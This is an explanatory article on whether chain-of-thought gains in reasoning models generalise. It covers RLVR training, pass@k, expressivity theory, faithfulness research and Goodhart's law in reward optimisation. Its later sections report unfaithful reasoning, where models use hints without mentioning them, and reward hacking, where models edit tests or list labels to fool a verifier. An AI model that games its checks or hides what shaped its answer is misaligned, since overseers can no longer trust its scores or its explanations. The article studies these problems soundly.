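# Do the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning in language models generalise?

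## What is a reasoning mode, and what would it mean for its gains to generalise?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a problem immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and a reasoning mode is the setting that turns this behaviour on.

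Reasoning models score higher than ordinary ones on tests of logic, mathematics and programming, and few researchers dispute the scores. These gains generalise if they also appear on problems unlike those the developers trained on. Researchers call the difference between training and test problems distribution shift, and most of the disagreement is about how large this shift can be before the gains disappear. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell grants that chain-of-thought reasoning improves accuracy, but her group at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models doing well on carefully designed visual puzzles by using shortcuts.

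### From a prompt to a dial

In 2022 chain of thought was only a way of wording a prompt. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples, with their reasoning steps, before the question. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues left out the examples and told the model to think step by step. Both methods improved answers to simple logic and mathematics problems without changing the models' weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

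In 2024, OpenAI trained o1 to produce a chain of thought by default. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published its weights, so outsiders could study a reasoning model directly. DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1's chains of thought, a method called distillation. Researchers often use these smaller models because they take little compute to run.

By late 2026, the reasoning setting had become a choice of several levels. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were all released that November as flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon offers low, medium and high thinking. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 add two higher levels, and neither lets developers turn thinking off. Some cheaper models still do. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting,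 according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and users of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 can disable thinking at all but the top two levels.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by letting it try things and rewarding what succeeds. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, an automatic check such as a comparison with a known answer or a run of unit tests on a piece of code. No person has to grade anything, so developers can run the procedure at very large scale. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe RLVR as the key driver behind o1, DeepSeek-R1 and their kind. Training starts from a base model, meaning here the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and goes round a loop:

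1. Take a problem from the training set and sample several outputs from the current model. Sampling involves chance, so the outputs differ. Yue and colleagues drew eight per problem in their own training runs.
2. Run the verifier on each output. A correct final answer earns 1, anything else 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each output's reward. If two of eight outputs are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
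4. Change the weights slightly so that outputs above the average become more probable and outputs below it less so. Then sample again from the updated model.

Most of the open models that Yue and colleagues examined were trained with GRPO, the algorithm that compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO usually also divides the difference by the spread of rewards within the group. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to estimate what reward to expect. Because step 3 subtracts the average, a problem produces no update if all eight outputs are wrong or all eight are right, since every reward then equals the average. RLVR therefore improves the model on problems that it already solves some of the time.

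The loop pushes up a single quantity, the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[V(x,y)]\right]$$

Here x is a problem drawn from the training distribution D, y is an output that the model π with weights θ writes in response, and V is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a random training problem. It doesn't include improvement on problems outside D, which may well occur as a by-product, but whether it does is an empirical question.

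The verifier V is narrow too. It usually checks only the final answer, though some set-ups add a small reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. A chain of thought with two errors that cancel therefore gets the same reward as a sound one. V's output is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once someone makes it a target.

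### One attempt or many

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the next try, so its score depends on how many tries the tester allows. Pass@1 is the chance that a single output is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, testers sample n outputs, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways of choosing k outputs from the n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain no correct output. Hence

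$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}$$

and the score for the whole test is the average over its problems. With ten outputs of which two are correct, pass@1 comes to 0.2 and pass@5 to 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 20% and compute 1 − 0.8⁵ instead. That gives 0.67, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

The choice of k in pass@k can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has two problems, and model A always solves one and never the other, while model B solves each in 2% of its attempts. A leads on pass@1 by 50% to 2%, but on pass@128 A still has 50% and B has about 92%. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal between open models trained with RLVR and their base models, and researchers still argue about what it means.

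Pass@k credits a model with a solution even if nobody could tell which of its answers was correct, so it measures whether a model can solve a problem at least once and is a poor guide to everyday usefulness. Large k also rewards guessing, since a random choice among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests, and for mathematics they read chains of thought by hand. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, they took the questions that a model got right at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such questions and wrote at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the GSM8K result, though the samples are small. On a harder competition test, the figures were five of six for the base model and four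 of six for the trained model.

### What a higher score can mean

Suppose RLVR raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 40% to 60%. The hopeful interpretation is that the model has become better at working through problems in general. If so, most of the improvement should persist on problems written after the developers collected the training data, and some should appear in subjects that the training left out, such as law or biology.

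The gain could also be real but limited to problems like those in training. New problems alone will not reveal this, because next year's edition of a mathematics contest will resemble earlier ones, and a model fitted closely to that kind of problem will do well on it. A more revealing test is to change the numbers, add an irrelevant sentence or lengthen the chain of steps a solution needs, and see whether the trained model's lead over its base model shrinks. Testing the model in another subject checks for the same limit using problems less like the training ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, leans towards the view that the gains are narrow. He told Quanta Magazine that a model can improve at code and mathematics without learning a general procedure, because it can absorb enough examples of what the steps look like and combine them into something that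 passes the check. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects one well-known piece of sceptical evidence, a set of results from Apple, as a training quirk of models that are now obsolete.

Sharpening means making a model more likely to give correct solutions that it could already produce with many attempts. Researchers can test for it by giving the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts, raising that number from one into the hundreds, and seeing whether the gap between them closes. Sharpening is a lesser achievement for someone asking whether training creates new abilities, but a rise from one success in fifty to nine in ten is most of what matters to a user who wants one answer and can't check it.

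Finally, the extra 20 points may come partly from how the models were tested. The test problems may have been in the training data (contamination), in which case the score will drop on new problems. A lenient scorer may accept answers that a stricter one would reject. The trained model may have had more attempts or a longer token limit. Formatting can also affect the score. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often give badly formatted or even nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples, and a scorer that looks for the answer in a particular place will mark those responses down even if the mathematics is correct. Training that only fixes the formatting can then raise the score without improving the reasoning.

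Several of these explanations can be true at once. Of the 20 points, some might come from sharpening, a few from formatting, and the rest might carry over to physics but not to law. A single overall figure is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation, and the tests are most useful together.

### Three comparisons that people run together

Reports of "gains from reasoning" rest on three different comparisons. One compares the same model with thinking on and thinking off. Since the weights are identical, the difference comes from the chain of thought itself, or at least from the extra computation spent on writing it. But a model trained mostly with thinking on may be unusually weak with it off, which would inflate the gap.

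Outsiders can no longer cleanly compare the strongest models of late 2026 with reasoning on and off, because they can't turn the reasoning off. They can compare low effort with maximum effort, but that changes more than the reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* says the company's effort setting affects every token in a response, and that lower effort also means fewer and terser calls to tools such as search or a code interpreter. A better score at high effort might therefore come from more searching. Anthropic also warns in *Steering thinking* that a high setting doesn't guarantee any thinking on a particular request. Clean on-off results therefore have to come from smaller or older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which did no reasoning unless the developer asked for it, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*.

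Another approach compares a trained model with its base model, which isolates what reinforcement learning added if the tester treats both alike. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, the same sampling settings and, in mathematics, the same limit of 16,384 tokens. What the comparison shows also depends on which model serves as the base. DeepCoder-14B, a coding model in their study, started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that was already a reasoning model, so the comparison captures only the last stage of training. A small gain there would not show that reasoning training as a whole adds little.

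The third comparison, between a new model and an older one, is the one product announcements usually include. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1. A gain that large is strong evidence about what the newer model can do, but not about reasoning in particular, because both models are reasoning models and both ran at high effort settings. New training data, a different model size or a better harness (the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test) could each account for part of the gain. Only the on-off comparison and the trained-against-base comparison isolate the effect of reasoning.

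The evidence is lopsided because comparing a reasoning model with its base model requires access to the base model, which outsiders generally have only for open families such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Yue and colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters for mathematics. For closed frontier models, the public mostly gets scores comparing new models with old ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw chains of thought. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including sceptics, all acknowledged that negative findings, especially those on small open models, may not hold for the newest commercial models.

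## What do the written steps contribute to the answer?

It is a little surprising that written steps can improve a model's answers, because the model has the same weights with or without them and they add no new facts about the problem. Researchers have two well-developed explanations. Writing lets the model do more computation in sequence, and it lets the model combine facts that it learned separately. Even if both explanations are correct, the steps may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

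### A fixed amount of work per token

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, and each position can draw on what the layer below computed for earlier positions. The layers run one after another, so a network with 60 layers can do about 60 rounds of computation, each building on the last, before it produces a token. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the length of the problem.

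Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass through the layers can start from a result that earlier passes worked out. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain of thought.

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps them in pairs. Where does A end up?

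| Swap positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |

A model that writes out the right-hand column produces each new line by applying one swap to the previous line, so the five-hundredth swap is in principle no harder than the fifth. A model that must answer at once has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It can save time by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for five swaps and ten rounds for a thousand. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model has a fixed number of layers.

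This becomes a real obstacle only with five or more objects. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) recounts a result that a fixed number of layers can track four or fewer objects through any number of reshufflings. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, because every other problem in the class can be converted into it. NC¹ contains the problems that a circuit can solve if its depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairwise merging above. Under realistic limits on numerical precision, transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, where the circuit's depth stays fixed. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it, so the impossibility results below are conditional on that belief.

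Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, on this assumption, no transformer of fixed depth can compose lists of every length of reshufflings of five objects without written steps. A transformer can do it if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. They then trained small transformers from scratch on the task. Even shallow networks did well with steps, while accuracy without them was about 20% in most settings, the same as guessing randomly among five positions.

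Worked steps also give the training procedure more information to learn from, so Li and colleagues tested whether that explained the benefit. They trained further models to predict the same partial results at each position, without feeding those results back in as input. These models had the extra information but not the extra depth, and they couldn't solve the five-object task well. So the benefit came from feeding the stored results back into the network.

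### How much power a given number of steps buys

The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let t(n) stand for the number of written tokens on an input of length n, and bounded what a transformer can do from both sides:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

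CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about t(n) tokens. The right side means that the transformer can solve only problems that a machine with about t(n) + log n cells of memory can solve. These bounds give the following results for particular chain lengths.

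| Tokens written before the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable in logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, including the tracking of five objects |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic chain is very short (about ten tokens for a thousand-token problem), and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where one helps. Their positive results assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which one position uses information from others, and a slightly generalised version of a standard normalisation step. These assumptions are mild, and the overall findings still hold. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still places essentially every known result without a chain of thought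 inside TC⁰, and reports that an unbounded chain lets a transformer simulate any Turing machine.

Feng and colleagues proved a similar contrast for ordinary mathematics. Under the same assumption, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions, or solve systems of linear equations, at every size. If a transformer writes out the derivation, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. Writing the derivation is easier, even though it is longer than the answer, because each line is easy given the line before.

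They also trained small models on these tasks and on two textbook problems about sequences, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on every task, even though the derivation for a system of five equations could take roughly 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, and adding layers didn't fix this on the larger problems.

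### What a model can express and what it can learn

All these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Training might never find them, or might find weights that work only for problems about as long as the training examples. Feng and colleagues found some encouraging evidence on length. Their arithmetic model learned from expressions with up to 15 operators and still did well on those with 16 to 18, though these are only slightly longer.

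Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied an idealised model of learning in which a transformer sees ever longer examples and must eventually find a procedure that keeps working beyond them. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions, a chain of thought meets this standard only for problems inside TC⁰. Under these conditions, the extra power shown by the earlier theorems disappears once the model has to learn a procedure from short cases and apply it to long ones.

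Results written in earlier steps become harder to retrieve as the chain grows, because the model must copy long strings and find the latest entry for a particular item among many older ones. Transformers tend to do both unreliably beyond the lengths they trained on. To address this, Kraus and colleagues give each position its own label, called a signpost, and record only changes ("position 3: A to D") instead of whole states. They proved that, with an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that extends to longer problems.

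Their experiments agree with the theory, on a small scale. They trained models of 25 million parameters on lengths up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. When the task was to decide whether a string contains an even number of ones, a plain chain of thought failed on longer strings, but one that recorded changes still worked at twice the training length. On the five-object task, signposts alone kept performance good up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved it further. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama-3.3-70B), especially on longer problems. None of the three is a reasoning model, so it remains open whether reinforcement learning leads larger models to use such formats without anyone designing them.

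### Joining facts learned separately

Many questions don't need hundreds of steps in sequence. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers an explanation that fits these questions better, based on how training text is organised. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has hardly seen.

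In symbols, let A be what the model knows, C what it wants to know, and B something that links them. If A tells us nothing more about C once B is known, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The model may have good estimates of both factors on the right but a useless direct estimate of the left side. Prystawski and colleagues proved this for a simple chain of variables in which only neighbours appear together in the training data. The model's direct estimate for two distant variables then treats every value as equally likely, and going through the intermediate variables brings the estimate closer to the truth.

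They then trained transformers on artificial data from networks of 100 variables. For 25 pairs of strongly related variables, no training sample contained both members of the pair. Intermediate steps improved the estimates for these pairs only when the training samples consisted of small neighbourhoods of connected variables. Models that chose their own intermediate variables gained about as much as models that received the ideal ones.

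This is already a modest form of generalisation, because the model answers a question whose parts it never saw together. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) studied a model that has learned single steps and must chain T of them to solve a kind of problem for which it has seen no complete solution. They showed that its expected error on the new problem is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the individual steps, and that the constant doesn't grow with T. The sum does grow with T, so if the chance of a mistake is 1% at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one mistake can be as high as 20%. They also constructed a task where every mistake reaches the final answer, so there is no general guarantee that the error will grow more slowly than this sum.

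The guarantee requires two conditions. First, each written state must contain everything the next step depends on. In experiments with symbolic tasks, tracking the state explicitly proved crucial. Second, the individual steps must be familiar from training. If they differ, the bound gains an extra term for each step and can become too loose to guarantee anything useful. On this account, a chain of thought should generalise well to new combinations of known steps, but there is no comparable reason to expect it to supply steps the model never learned.

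### Where steps have helped

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared a prompted chain of thought with a direct answer, which gave 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

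Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave the same result. Gains reached 66.9% on GSM8K and 41.6% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, while questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

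Sprague and colleagues also split symbolic problems into two stages, setting up a formal plan and carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mostly with the second stage, as the serial-computation theory predicts, because calculations have intermediate results worth storing. A conventional solver working from the model's plan did better still. There is less support for the fact-chaining explanation. Chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require the model to combine several facts. The models may already have been able to combine the facts without written steps, but the result is a reason not to assume that steps help whenever a question has several parts.

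These figures are for prompted models from just before reasoning models appeared, and Sprague and colleagues themselves called for models trained more heavily to use a chain of thought. Their results are good evidence of what prompting did in 2024, but we can't infer much from them about how a model like GPT-6.2 Astra performs on law or medicine.

### When the text is not doing the work

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The theory so far allows unfaithful ones, because it requires some tokens to carry useful results forward but not that a person be able to read those results in the text.

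In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. On two artificial tasks, one of which was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, the models with dots solved cases that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

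But dots have not always worked. Li and colleagues cite an earlier test by Jason Wei's group in which prompting a language model to write dots did no better than a direct answer. Pfau's models needed specially designed training before they could use the dots. Dots also suit only some kinds of task. Because every dot is the same, writing one stores no result and adds no depth, only room to work in parallel. That suits a search through many independent triples. Tracking five objects through a long list of swaps is different because each state depends on the one before, and the proof by Li and colleagues rules out dots there as firmly as it rules out an immediate answer.

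In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kambhampati's group changed the content of the steps but kept their format. They trained transformers to solve mazes, using the record of a search algorithm as the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine reports that replacing the correct records with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not degrade performance. Even models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid one and then gave a correct solution. Feng and colleagues had seen a weaker effect, in which a three-layer model kept over 95% accuracy although 30% of its training examples had a missing step and a wrong token, but most of the steps were still right. The maze models learned equally well from records unrelated to the maze they were solving, so the meaning of the steps can't have been what helped in this task. However, these models were trained for one formal task, and the result may not apply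 to general reasoning models.

In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much individual steps affect the answer in leading open reasoning models. On benchmark mathematics questions, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect, and removing half of the steps barely hurt performance, according to Quanta Magazine. Steps with little effect on one answer can still be useful. Checking a correct calculation changes nothing, but the same kind of check may prevent an error on another problem. And if a result appears three times, deleting one mention still leaves the other two.

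In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether chains of thought omit things that influence the answer. It gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. This shows that chains of thought leave out influences on the answer. But following a hint takes no long calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything about the hint. The test is therefore much weaker evidence about whether the written steps of a long derivation contribute to its answer.

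### The dispute of 2026

In a summary for Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, whose work with visual puzzles appeared in the previous section, said that reasoning models do perform better, that the text they produce isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them, and that much of it isn't useful and can be removed. Little of the evidence above contradicts her. Researchers disagree about what kind of process produces the better performance.

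Kambhampati calls what the model does "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. He argues that the intermediate tokens add material to the context that makes a suitable continuation more likely. He compares this to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues that a chain of thought constrains the model to imitate the form of reasoning in its training data, so it predicts limited generalisation. It is a theoretical position paper and reports no experiment that would distinguish imitation from other explanations.

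Kambhampati also finds it implausible that a language model would work through the steps before solving a problem, because describing the steps is much harder than guessing the solution. The theorems on sequential problems are evidence against this. Feng and colleagues showed that a small network can write a derivation whose answer it could not produce directly. Kambhampati adds "given the way that LLMs are trained", and part of his argument survives with this qualification, because a network does not always learn what it can express, as Kraus and colleagues showed. But the qualification makes his claim an empirical one about training.

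Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that the model "is reasoning like a human would". His example is an OpenAI model's proof that settled a well-known open problem in geometry in 2026, which he says the model produced without an outside proof checker. He told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can judge from the rewritten summary whether the argument is sound, but not how the original tokens contributed to it. Bubeck also says that the failures in Apple's results ended with GPT-5.5, but he gave no new measurements to support this.

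The training method gives some reason to side with the sceptics, at least on faithfulness. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward faithfulness.

### Does an unfaithful chain of thought mean a brittle gain?

If the written steps don't show how the model got its answer, it doesn't follow that the model isn't really reasoning, or that its gains will disappear on unfamiliar problems. The process that produced the answer differs from the one described, but it could be a good general method or a shallow one.

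Correct, meaningful steps are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise. In the maze experiments, models trained on irrelevant records wrote meaningless chains of thought, yet they matched models trained on correct records and in some cases did better on mazes unlike the training set. Kraus and colleagues trained models on correct, readable states, in tasks that can't be solved without writing the state down, but the models with plain formats still failed on longer problems.

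If a model works by approximate retrieval, mostly combining familiar solutions, its gains from chain-of-thought should fade as problems move away from the training data. They would fade just as much if every chain of thought were faithful, so this prediction depends entirely on the retrieval hypothesis. Only tests on changed problems can check that hypothesis.

Unfaithfulness matters for generalisation in a more limited way, because it can hide a brittle method. A model that follows a hint and writes a plausible derivation will look competent until the hint is gone, and readers can't tell from its chain of thought that it relied on the hint. Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold writes no explanation, and nobody knows quite what associations it relies on, but it is useful, and scientists can check its predictions against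 experiments. When a reasoning model's answer is hard to check, a reader has little besides the chain of thought to go on, and Mitchell worries that the model may be right for the wrong reasons.

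## How can a score rise without the ability it is meant to measure?

RLVR makes whatever the verifier accepts more probable. If the verifier accepts some outputs that a careful reader would reject, training makes those more probable too, and they count as successes in the score. This kind of problem is known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control, and people now apply the law well beyond economics.

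Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, often operating together, by which a score can rise without the ability it is meant to measure. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and therefore selects for high M. Here the regulator is the developer, M is the verifier's verdict or a test score, and G is the ability to solve problems of that kind by sound reasoning.

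### Four ways for a score and a goal to come apart

**Regressional** Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus random error, then selecting for high M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky errors. For normally distributed quantities, with an independent error that averages zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected size of the shortfall:

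$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

where μ is the average of G. Suppose developers save many versions of a model during training, with true accuracies that vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds random error of the same size. A version that scores 66% then has an expected true accuracy of 63%. Something similar happens with single outputs in RLVR, where a lucky guess earns the same reward as a worked solution. No inexact metric avoids this effect, but it is fairly mild, because G still rises with M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the metric is can correct for it.

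**Extremal** Goodhart happens when selection pushes M into a range where its old relationship with G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. Similarly, a reasoning model can behave in ways outside the range where the check was validated. Three unit tests may catch most of a weak coding model's mistakes but be much worse at catching a strong model's subtler ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier that works without a reference answer. The share of wrong outputs it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

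**Causal** Goodhart happens when someone acts on a cause of a score in a way that changes how the score relates to the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two school tests with correlated results. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores may rise on both, but a student's result on one test then predicts the result on the other less well. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) points out that coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores on those parts and makes the test worse at predicting performance elsewhere. A reasoning model can likewise learn a test's format, such as where to put the final answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Contamination breaks the connection between score and ability more directly.

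**Adversarial** Goodhart requires a second agent that responds to the metric in pursuit of its own goals. The standard example is a story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A reasoning model would do the same if it deliberately exploited the scorer, for instance by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models that should have stated a general rule instead listed the labels of the individual examples, and a verifier that checked only the labels accepted these answers.

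It is debatable whether a language model under training counts as a second agent. Reinforcement learning strengthens any accepted output that appears in the samples, whether or not the model has anything like an aim. But a model that can infer how its scorer works may find outputs that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, so the adversarial variant probably matters more as models get stronger.

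### A reward that rises, peaks and falls

Before RLVR, developers mostly trained chat models against a learned reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking both the proxy score and the gold score.

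They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n, the language model's weights stay the same, and the experimenter samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

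$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is zero if the optimised model π and the starting model π₀ behave identically, and it grows as π produces responses that were improbable under π₀. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's true reward set to zero, the measured true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

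The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the peak for best-of-n is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

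Best-of-n sampling moves outputs away from the original model's slowly as n grows. The KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, and d is its square root, so a thousand samples give d ≈ 2.4 and sixty thousand give only d ≈ 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

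The fall in true reward is harder to explain than the rise. Regressional Goodhart can't cause it under the assumptions above, because the true reward would always increase with the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. Suppose longer answers tend to be better in the proxy's training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and at first pushing for longer answers improves them. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data. At that point extra length adds nothing or makes the answers worse, but the proxy still rewards it.

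Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which fits this explanation if they learn a relationship that holds over a wider range. More training data also helped. A larger language model reached its peak true reward at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. The experiments used GPT-3-era models and one network in place of human judgement, and Gao and colleagues didn't expect the models to be capable of adversarial strategies.

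*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for truth. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

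Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculated in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K grows to match log M, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Allowing K to grow much faster than log M risks over-optimisation. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

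### Why an exact answer check is still a proxy

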